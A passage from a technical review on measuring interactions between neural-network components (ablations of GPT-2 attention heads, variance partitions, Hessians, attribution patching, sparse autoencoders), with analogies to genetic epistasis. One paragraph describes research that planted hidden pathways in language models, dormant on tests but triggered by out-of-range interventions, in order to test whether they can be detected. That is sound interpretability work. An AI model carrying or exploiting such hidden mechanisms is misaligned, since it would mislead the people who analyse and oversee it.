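The heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse. Removing them does considerable damage, but restoring just one has almost no effect, because its signal is useful only if later heads also receive the other inputs they depend on. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.51. In the larger GPT-2 medium it is 0.15, so the two methods give largely different rankings of which heads matter in that model.

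Removing the 26 heads in the circuit lowers the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is missing. This pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 prompts tested, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it.

### What the sign of an interaction means

Backup and copy suppression both produce positive interactions, although they are very different mechanisms. The effects of removing each component alone distinguish them. All values in this table measure damage, so a negative value means that the removal improved the output. The two name-mover examples use the margin to measure damage, and the others use the percentage increase in loss.

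| Pattern | Components | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Primary and backup name movers | 0.46 | 0.35 | 1.87 | +1.06 |
| Suppression | Primary and negative name movers | 0.30 | −2.27 | −0.14 | +1.83 |
| Overlap | Rows 227 and 161 | 698.9 | 287.2 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| Cancellation | Rows 161 and 749 | 287.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

With backup, removing either component alone does damage, and removing both does much more. With suppression, removing one component helps, but mainly while the other is present. Overlap and cancellation both give negative interactions, but under cancellation, removing both components does less damage than removing just one of them.

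Components that work in sequence also interact negatively, because removing either one stops the signal. On the name task, each S-inhibition head depends on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

Papers use "redundancy" for interactions of opposite signs, which makes their results easy to misread. If redundancy means having a spare, as in an OR gate, the interaction in damage is positive. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the word for negative interactions in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. In the most extreme pair of heads, the drops in output from removing each head separately add up to 2.244, but removing both lowers the output by only 0.732.

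The paper attributes this to the heads having similar functions, but overlap alone doesn't explain the numbers. The separate drops add up to 2.244, so at least one of them must be 1.12 or more. Removing both heads is therefore less harmful than removing that one alone, which is closer to the cancellation in SmolLM2.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses "redundancy" in the same way for medical language models. In one, AlphaMed-8B, removing a set of attention heads and a set of neurons together did about 24% less damage than the sum of the separate effects. The paper describes this as a single, unreplicated measurement and doesn't interpret the smaller interactions it found in other models.

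*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed number per pair can't show how features work together. Its main example is a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. All the function's variance is third-order. Some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair, while others divide the third-order effect among the pairs as if it were pairwise.

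They propose measuring each feature's contribution with every possible combination of the other features. *Uniqueness* is the smallest of these contributions. *Redundancy* is the feature's contribution on its own minus the smallest, and *synergy* is the largest minus the contribution on its own. In the three-input example, each feature has zero uniqueness, zero redundancy and a synergy of one half.

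In a test on ten heads from the GPT-2 name circuit, head 9.6, a primary name mover, had negative uniqueness, which means that it makes the prediction worse in at least one context. The method is useful for finding such reversals, but its scores depend on the most extreme contexts, even if those are rare. The example also isn't a problem for the genetic partition if the analyst fits the third-order term.

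### Attention heads in Llama

The studies so far start from the intact model or use a chosen set of components. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They separately analyzed the first three layers, three consecutive middle layers and the last three layers. For each group of 96 heads, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history under 5,000 random combinations of heads. Because the combinations were random, the coefficients are close to reference-free.

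Interactions account for more of the fitted model's squared coefficients in the deeper layers, and most of the increase comes from interactions between heads in the same layer. Modeling interactions also helped Butler and colleagues choose which heads to keep. The heads selected using ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on the remaining 111 questions than those selected using an additive model or the best of 5,000 random selections.

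The selections were still better on new questions, which is good evidence that interactions matter. The evidence about where the interactions occur is weaker. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can respond to another's removal the way a backup head does. Their interactions must come from later steps, or from the way the experiment removes heads and measures the output.

Two features of the experiment could contribute to the measured interactions. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to make up for the loss. Removing one head therefore amplifies its neighbours, which creates interactions within a layer even if the heads' effects would otherwise add. Accuracy also changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so two small effects can change an answer together even if neither would alone. Neither feature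 is specific to the deeper layers, so they don't by themselves explain why interactions increase with depth. Repeating the analysis with logits instead of accuracy, and without the scaling, would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Choosing components and replacing them

Most of these experiments can show that strong interactions exist, but not how common they are. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, but Erramilli tested only groups that earlier researchers had identified, partly by looking for backup. The ten DNABERT-2 rows were candidates because of their extreme activations. *Structure is not mechanism* describes its results on multiple rows as "single-model existence proofs". Butler and colleagues did include every head in the Llama layers they studied, but they tested only one model on one set of questions.

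The size of an interaction also depends on what replaces the removed component. Wang and colleagues replace a head's output with its average over prompts with unrelated names. This removes the information about the repeated name but keeps the average output, which later parts of the network may rely on as a constant. Setting the output to zero would remove both.

In Erramilli's experiment, this choice nearly doubles the third-order term, from 0.32 to 0.60, and reverses the direction of one single effect. Replacing the primary name movers with their average output lowers the margin by 0.30, but the reported totals imply that replacing them with zeros raises it by about 0.12. The ranking of the pairwise interactions is therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

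Genetic knockouts have a similar problem, since deleting a gene and disabling its protein can have different effects. But a broken gene can also occur in a natural population, where selection acts on it. *The Hydra Effect* notes that self-repair protects a language model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. A backup interaction may therefore reveal little about how the intact model reaches its answer. Copy suppression, however, does occur in the intact model, where head 10.7 lowers the logits of repeated words on ordinary text.

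## When states are continuous rather than discrete

An ablation experiment gives an attention head two states, intact and removed. But when a network runs normally, the head outputs a list of numbers that can each take any value in some range, and an experimenter can halve the output, double it or change it slightly. Amino acid substitutions can't be adjusted this way, since no amino acid is halfway between lysine and arginine. An experimenter can still partition the variance when states are continuous, but the results depend on how far they move each feature.

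### Integrals in place of averages

The terms are defined as before, except that averages over a list of states become integrals weighted by how likely each input value is. Hahn and colleagues require the features to be independent and the square of the output to have a finite mean. Under these conditions, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance. This continuous version of functional ANOVA is often called the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition.

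The Ishigami function, mentioned earlier for its mean dimension, is a convenient example:

y = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

Each input is equally likely to take any value between −π and π. Integrating gives these terms:

| Term | Formula | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.95 sin x₁ | 31% |
| x₂ | 7 sin² x₂ − 3.5 | 44% |
| x₃ | 0 | 0% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.5) sin x₁ | 24% |

The average of x₃⁴ is about 19.5, which raises the average coefficient of sin x₁ from 1 to 2.95. The input x₃ has no additive effect because it only scales sin x₁, which averages to zero.

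Each additive effect is now a curve instead of a list of numbers. The curve for x₂ is symmetric around zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat, and x₂ = −1 and x₂ = +1 give the same average output. An experimenter who tested only those two values, or fitted only straight lines, would miss the largest term in the function.

### What continuity takes away

In the receptor library, the experimenter can average 8,000 measurements for each amino acid at a site, but an activation of exactly 0.7312 might occur only once. To estimate its effect, we have to assume that nearby values have similar effects, either by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping values into bins, as ORACLE does.

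Some quantities can be estimated without assuming discrete states. The redrawing method for total indices works unchanged on continuous inputs, so Hoyt and Owen could estimate the mean dimension of an image network without listing combinations of pixel values.

The experimenter also has to choose a range for each feature. If the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs are spread evenly over the same range, the shares are:

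| Range of each input | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 98% | 2% |

Chemistry determines the list of possible amino acids, but no similar constraint sets the range of an activation, so the experimenter has to choose that range. The values the activation takes on ordinary text are a sensible choice, though they depend on the text used.

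### Computing the integrals with another network

Estimating one of these integrals by sampling can take 10,000 or more evaluations with five inputs. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, need only 32. They train a network N so that its mixed partial derivative, the result of differentiating it once by every input, matches the function f that they want to decompose. The integral of f then depends only on the values of N at the corners of the region. With two inputs that run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, it is

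∬ f = N(u₁, u₂) − N(l₁, u₂) − N(u₁, l₂) + N(l₁, l₂)

With five inputs, the region of integration has 2⁵ = 32 corners. To integrate over only some of the inputs, the method evaluates the corners for those inputs and differentiates with respect to the rest.

On the Ishigami function, the method estimated variance shares of 30.5%, 43.9% and 25.6%, against true values of 31.4%, 44.2% and 24.4%. Limmer and colleagues also tested it on a simulated piston with seven inputs. The typical prediction error was 0.039 with additive terms only, 0.016 after adding pairwise terms and 0.003 after adding third-order terms. Pairwise terms therefore removed about 83% of the squared error left by the additive model, and third-order terms removed most of the rest.

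The method is practical for up to about ten inputs. Training took about seven times as long as for an ordinary network in the piston test, and with eight inputs and little data the predictions were clearly worse than an ordinary network's. GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position in each layer, so the method could handle only a few chosen directions. The method also decomposes only networks trained for the purpose, so to study an existing network, an experimenter would have to train a new one on its outputs and check that the two agree.

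### The interaction share grows with the size of the change

Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and each input is either +ε or −ε with equal probability. The additive effects have a total variance of 2ε² and the interaction has a variance of ε⁴, so the interaction's share is ε²/(2 + ε²). If each input instead takes any value between −ε and +ε with equal probability, the share falls to ε²/(6 + ε²), because most values are closer to zero.

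| ε | Share with two states, −ε and +ε | Share with all values from −ε to +ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% |

The function is the same in every row. Any smooth function looks additive if the perturbations to its inputs are small enough, unless its slopes are all zero at the starting point. A large additive share from small perturbations is therefore weak evidence that features don't interact.

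*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a similar result for experiments that paste in activations from another prompt. The interactions scale with the distance between the original and pasted activations, and they are negligible if the network is nearly linear between them. The same pair of heads may thus interact much less when the two prompts differ by one name than when they are unrelated.

### Half-strength and full ablation in DNABERT-2

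If an interaction is a simple product of two changes, doubling both changes multiplies it by four. *Structure is not mechanism* reports a much larger increase for two interacting rows of weights in DNABERT-2. When both rows were halved, the interaction in the loss was 0.053. Removing both rows, which doubles each change, gave an interaction of 2.012, about 38 times as large.

Doubling the change would increase even a fifth-power term only 32-fold. Most of the interaction must therefore appear between half strength and full removal. The model might keep working until the rows' combined contribution falls below some threshold, but two strengths aren't enough to show the shape of the curve. Measurements at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% removal would show whether the loss rises steadily or suddenly. The paper cautions that full ablation can cause nonlinear failure in a model.

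The models fitted to all ten rows show a different pattern from the size example. At half strength, adding pairwise terms raised the held-out R² from 0.517 to 0.888, a gain of 0.37. At full strength the gain was only 0.21, from 0.581 to 0.790. One plausible reason is that larger changes bring in third-order terms or curvature that a pairwise model can't describe. The pairwise model leaves 11% of the variance unexplained at half strength and 21% at full strength. Each figure comes from only 20 held-out combinations, so the comparison is rough. The same pair ranked first at both strengths, so which pairs are strong may be more stable than how strong they are.

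### Why gradients and finite changes differ

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature begins to move, while an ablation or a mutation measures the total change when the feature moves to another state. The two measurements can disagree. For example, the functions x and x³ both equal −1 at x = −1 and +1 at x = +1, so an experiment with only those two states can't distinguish them. But the slope at both points is 1 for x and 3 for x³. The function (3x − x³)/2 has the same two values and a slope of zero at both points.

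All three functions have an average slope of 1 between −1 and +1, because the average slope over an interval is the total change divided by the distance. The discrepancy comes from measuring the slope only at the ends. This is the risk noted earlier for the Arcadia Science method, whose network was trained only on inputs of −1 and +1.

A derivative at one point can also misrepresent an interaction between two inputs. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁³x₂³ agree whenever both inputs are −1 or +1, so they have the same epistasis. The cross-derivative, which measures how the slope in x₁ changes with x₂, is 1 everywhere for x₁x₂, but for x₁³x₂³ it is 9 at those four points and 0 at the center. The interaction computed from the four points equals the integral of the cross-derivative over the square with those points as corners, so the cross-derivative at one point is a reliable measure of the interaction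 only if it is nearly constant across the square.

Averaged derivatives can still provide an upper limit on a Sobol index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes how the average squared slope for an input, multiplied by a constant that depends on the input's distribution, limits that input's index. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) does the same for interactions, using cross-derivatives. A small average can therefore rule out a large interaction, but a large average doesn't establish one, because the limit can be far above the actual value. For x³, with x spread evenly between −1 and +1, the limit on the variance is 0.73 and the actual variance is 0.14.

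These limits also require a suitable continuous distribution. For example, if the only possible inputs are −1 and +1, with equal probability, the function (3x − x³)/2 has a variance of 1 but an average squared slope of zero.

### Reading interactions from the Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Its off-diagonal entries are the cross-derivatives for pairs of features, and its diagonal entries measure how the output curves as a single feature changes. The diagonal has no counterpart for features coded −1 and +1, because x² is always 1 for them. With continuous features, adding up the whole Hessian would mix curved additive effects with interactions.

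Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that such networks consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero and a method based on the Hessian finds no interactions at all. A single ReLU is enough to show how wrong this can be. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the function

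2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

is an AND gate. Its epistasis is 1, but its second derivatives are zero at all four combinations. The ordinary gradient is misleading too. With both inputs on, it predicts that switching one off will lower the output by 2, when the actual drop is 1.

Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek and colleagues, replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation and averages the second derivatives along the straight path from a baseline input to the input of interest. In a network trained on XOR, which gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on, the Hessian is zero at every data point because the output has levelled off there. Integrated Hessians correctly gives a negative interaction when both features are on.

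Integrated Hessians values aren't interchangeable with epistasis. For the output x₁x₂, the epistasis is 1 when both inputs change from 0 to 1. Integrated Hessians assigns a quarter of the total change to each feature alone and a quarter to each ordering of the pair, so the interaction receives only half. The method also requires a baseline, just as reference-based epistasis requires a starting genotype. Janizek and colleagues offer an alternative that averages over many baselines from the training data.

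### How large the errors are in language models

Running a language model separately for each component is slow, so researchers often use *attribution patching*. They calculate the gradient of the output with respect to every component at once, then multiply it by the change they would have made to each one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with the measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

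They then added a correction for curvature, either once or in five smaller steps along the path. The table gives the remaining error in four of the cases:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
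| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The single correction made the estimate worse on the name task in Pythia-410M because the change was so large that the curvature at the start did not describe the rest of the path well. On factual recall, neither version helped much. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the path still left an error of 63.9%, although with enough points this average must equal the measured effect. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or the two calculations differ in some other way.

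The errors can change which components appear important. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its measured effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Most of the curvature in a component's effect on the output comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that, for neurons, this curvature was nearly uncorrelated with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Their correction treats each component separately, so it improves estimates of single effects. Finding interactions between components would require the off-diagonal parts of the Hessian, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

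Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 test. The errors were also similar on the calibration prompts and on new ones, so measuring a few components directly could remove much of the error.

### Choosing the size of an intervention

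Erramilli gives a bound that explains why an intervention can be either too large or too small for measuring local effects. An experimenter changes some activations by an amount ε, measures the change in output and divides it by ε. The result differs from the sum of the local slopes by at most

(L/2) × D² × ε + τ/ε + ν

Here L is an upper bound on the curvature of the output, D² is the average squared size of the change when ε is 1, τ is the error in the measured difference, and ν is any sampling error that remains after the division. Larger interventions increase the error from curvature, while smaller ones magnify the measurement error.

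For example, if the curvature term is 0.02ε and τ is 0.5, the two terms sum to 0.52 at ε = 1, 0.20 at ε = 5 and 0.52 again at ε = 25. Erramilli offers the bound as a guide to design and doesn't estimate L or τ for a real network. Interactions contribute to the curvature, so they are also included as error in the bound. An experimenter who wants to measure interactions may need a larger change than the one that minimizes the bound.

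Multiplying gradient-based predictions by a single number can sometimes correct most of their error. Erramilli tested a small transformer by changing 32 parts of its internal state in combination. At ε = 5, predictions from the gradient had an average held-out R² of 0.943. At ε = 8, this fell to 0.818 because the output levelled off and the gradients overestimated the effects. Multiplying every prediction by the same fitted factor raised R² to 0.960, close to the 0.969 of a model fitted directly to the larger changes. Eight measurements were enough to reach 0.948.

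Most of the missing variance at ε = 8 came from an error of scale, though it could easily have been mistaken for interactions. Fitting a common scale factor before adding pairwise terms is an easy way to avoid this mistake. Rescaling was not enough in DNABERT-2, however, because no common factor can turn two small effects into a large joint one.

Erramilli also built an artificial system of 64 components in which some effects depended on pairs of components. At ε = 8, every additive method stayed below an R² of 0.5, with or without rescaling, while gradients combined with 24 measurements of the Hessian reached at least 0.95. This result depended on the system's constant curvature, which let Erramilli calculate the effect of a larger change exactly from the curvature at the starting point. A transformer's curvature can vary over the course of such a change.

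Pairwise terms aren't always needed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected additive map reached a held-out R² of 0.983 on one behavioural measure, and adding pairwise terms gave no detected gain.

### Activations that never occur in normal running

Every genotype in a combinatorial library is a real sequence that can be tested in a cell, but some combinations of activations may never occur in the network. Erramilli gives an example from a small transformer compiled from a known program. One internal coordinate stands for "true" and another for "false", and exactly one of them is on at any time. Setting both to zero made the output less accurate than a constant guess (R² = −0.51). Erramilli attributes this to the impossible state rather than to any harmful role of the two coordinates.

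Replacing each coordinate with its average wouldn't solve the problem, since a state that is "partly true and partly false" doesn't occur either. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that ablation results depend on the choice of replacement value, output measure and reference distribution, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

Pasting in values from other real inputs can still produce an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that mixing coordinates will eventually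 produce a point outside the natural set unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Genotype space is defined so that any state at one site can occur with any state at another. Continuous features need the same freedom to be independent, and the variances of the ordinary terms add up to the output variance only if the features are independent. If a network's natural activations don't include every combination of feature values, an experimenter must either vary the features independently, which produces some unnatural states, or use only natural states, which brings back the problems of correlated features.

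Unnatural states don't always invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues found them in three common types of intervention, and distinguished harmless cases from pernicious ones. A change is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, for example because their weights cancel it out. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network never normally uses, because the experiment may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. An interaction measured through such a pathway would be real for the altered network but wouldn't describe how the network normally works.

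*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could identify every intervention that had succeeded only because of the pathways.

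Two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying interventions that relied on hidden pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

Liu and Chen had more success by restricting each later neuron to the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then checking how much of the answer disappeared. This test scored at least 0.82 when individual neurons had left their normal range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. This harder case is likely to arise in studies of interactions, because they involve creating unusual combinations on purpose.

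In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen used an automated search for a way to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the information. The low figures are reassuring about ordinary patching but less so about setting whole groups of heads to zero, and the check can miss unusual combinations of neuron values.

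Some interventions stay close to normal activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after three types of intervention on Gemma 3, a Google language model, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction, and their lengths changed by no more than 10%. The paper describes both figures as well within natural variation. That is true of the lengths, but by the paper's own figures 95% of natural pairs have a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity just above 0.99 would be slightly unusual. Such small changes are less likely to activate a hidden pathway, but as the size example shows, they are also less likely to reveal an interaction.

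## When the features themselves are not fixed

A protein's chain determines its sites, so position 39 of GB1 is the same site in every laboratory's study. A network's activations have no comparable fixed set of features. GPT-2 small computes 768 activations at each position in a text, which together form a point in a 768-dimensional space. An analyst can describe that point using any 768 perpendicular directions. The choice of directions doesn't affect the network's output, but it can completely change how the output's variance divides into additive effects and interactions.

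The architecture provides some ready-made units, such as attention heads and neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for more meaningful directions in activation space. The set of directions they choose is their *basis*.

### Rotating the features

Suppose the output is x₁x₂, and both features are continuous, independent and average zero. The output is then a pure interaction. Now describe the same activations by two directions at 45 degrees to the original ones:

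u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Squaring gives u² = (x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²)/2 and v² = (x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²)/2. Their difference is 2x₁x₂, so

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2

Each term on the right contains only one feature, so the output is additive in u and v. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, u and v are independent as well, and the additive share rises from 0% to 100%. With other distributions, u and v are generally dependent, and computing their shares requires the generalised method described earlier.

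The rotation can also turn an additive output into a pure interaction, as when x₁² − x₂² becomes 2uv. Only a weighted sum of the features stays additive in every basis.

Every quadratic function has a rotation of its features that removes all its pairwise interactions. Rotating n directions involves n(n − 1)/2 independent angles, as many as there are pairs. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 angles but 41,664 triples, so a rotation can't usually remove all the third-order terms. A rotation that removes the interactions from one logit will usually leave some in another.

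A geneticist can't rotate two sites in this way. If x₁ and x₂ can each be only −1 or +1, then u is zero whenever they differ and v is zero whenever they agree. Both u and v can take three values, but only four of the nine combinations occur. The partition requires u and v to vary independently, which no experiment can achieve because changing u from √2 to 0 also changes v.

Geneticists can merge sites, however. If we treated two of the receptor's sites as one site with 400 states, the pairwise interactions between them would become additive effects. There are only a few ways to merge four sites, though, whereas two directions can be rotated in infinitely many ways.

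### The same program in two bases

Erramilli tested how much the basis matters on networks whose computations were known in advance. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer and labels the transformer's internal directions with the program's variables. Two of the programs detect "A followed by B" in strings of the letters A, B and C, but one stores the answer as a number and the other as true or false.

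When the basis included the finished detector, an additive model predicted the answer perfectly, because one direction already encoded it. When Erramilli restricted the basis to the features the detector combines, the current letter and the previous one, an additive model explained only about half the variance. Adding pairwise terms raised the held-out R² to 1.0, and the fit selected the correct pair, "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B".

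The loss of half the variance is what we would expect from an AND gate. If each letter occurs a third of the time, the earlier formula gives an interaction share of (1 − ⅓)/(1 + ⅓), or 50%. A control program that only output a property of the current letter was additive in both bases.

Predicting the detector's value doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Erramilli also removed the detector from the activations just before the output. The output's R² fell from 1.00 to −0.05 for the numeric program. It fell further for the true-or-false program, where the removal created the impossible state described earlier. Writing back a version of the detector reconstructed from additive terms restored the R² to only about 0.55 in both programs, while a version with pairwise terms restored it to 1.00.

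In the true-or-false program, the additive version had looked much better before this check, with an R² of 0.93 for the detector itself. It reproduced the common case, in which the pattern is absent, but missed the rare case that matters to the output. The check is strong evidence that the output depends on the detector, but it covers only the last step of the network, and Erramilli doesn't claim that the same reconstruction would work in an earlier layer.

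### More features than dimensions

Unlike a compiled model, a trained language model doesn't come with labels for its directions. Many researchers think such models also represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. This can work if only a few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

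A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate these features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its standard form:

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the list of activations, and z is a much longer list of coefficients. The function σ makes the coefficients non-negative and most of them zero. Each column of W_d is a learned direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by their coefficients, is ĥ, an approximation of h. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few coefficients active. A common version called TopK keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

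The learned directions form a *dictionary*. The main dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for GPT-2 have 16,384 directions, of which 64 are active at a time. With so many directions in 768 dimensions, the same activations have many possible descriptions, and the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets.

### Interactions between dictionary features

The features in an SAE add up to the activations, but their effects on the output may still interact in later layers. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) applied the variance partition to these effects in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text. They ran the model with 384 random subsets of these features, keeping each feature half the time. They then fitted additive and pairwise models to 256 of the runs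 and tested them on the other 128.

One study compared the SAE features with random rotations of the same 16 contributions, using three language models and six tasks. The additive model left less variance unexplained for the SAE features in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left a median of 2.2% unexplained, compared with 12.0% for the rotations.

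The rotations preserve the total of the 16 contributions and the average squared size of the changes to the activations, so the size of the intervention can't explain the gap. But they produce more unusual activations. Keeping a random subset of rotated contributions often makes an original feature's coefficient negative or larger than its original value. With 16 features, this happens to each one in roughly a third of the subsets. Without rotation, each SAE feature is either kept or removed. Some of the extra interaction may come from these unusual activations. The comparison with random rotations also doesn't show that the SAE features form the basis with the fewest interactions.

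The additive model did much worse when Ma and colleagues combined published steering directions, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They used 16 such directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response over 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. An additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and a pairwise model left 39%. Low interaction among features already active in a prompt is therefore poor evidence that features an experimenter adds will not interact.

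A dictionary can also turn a combination into a feature of its own. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can store the brand as a single direction, much like the finished detector in the compiled program. It can also use separate features for "star" and "coffee", but these can't distinguish the brand from a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features, so it can represent the brand as an interaction.

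These terms describe how features combine to form the activations, not how they affect the output. Their strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often features co-occurred, so they don't just reflect co-occurrence. A larger dictionary with room for more combinations could make a network look more additive even though its computation is the same.

### Whether two dictionaries agree

If SAEs recovered a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were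 shared.

Small dictionaries agree much better. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports high agreement for a dictionary of 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares three sizes:

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) | 512 | 91.8% |
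| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

The networks and matching rules differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Dictionary size isn't the only cause of the fall to 54.5%, because that dictionary also had 64 active features instead of 32. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls both when a dictionary gets larger and when more of its features are active.

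More training data makes features more reproducible, but reconstruction becomes good with much less data than reproducible features require. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict rule, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

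Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Together, these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs seemed to be learning different directions within that region, as in the rotation example. If so, two runs could identify the same important region but give different estimates of how much of its effect is interaction.

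However, the few most important features can be among the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. This doesn't contradict the general pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, because Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across the whole dictionary.

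A handful of enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. TopK training does not favor any one of these solutions, so each run produces a different set of features. Removing one of these features does damage mainly because the remaining components no longer cancel. Removing two that cancel each other could do less damage than removing one, which would look like a strong interaction but would result from the way the SAE split the direction.

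Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that also appeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement across the whole dictionary still ranged from 44% to 68%.

Features matched by the similarity of their directions may still affect a network's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image network, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between these changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes aren't accidental.

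A direct test of the genetic method would be to calculate the variance shares with several independently trained dictionaries. If the interaction share stayed the same while the features changed, the share would be a more reliable result than any individual interaction.

### Changing roles and changing lengths

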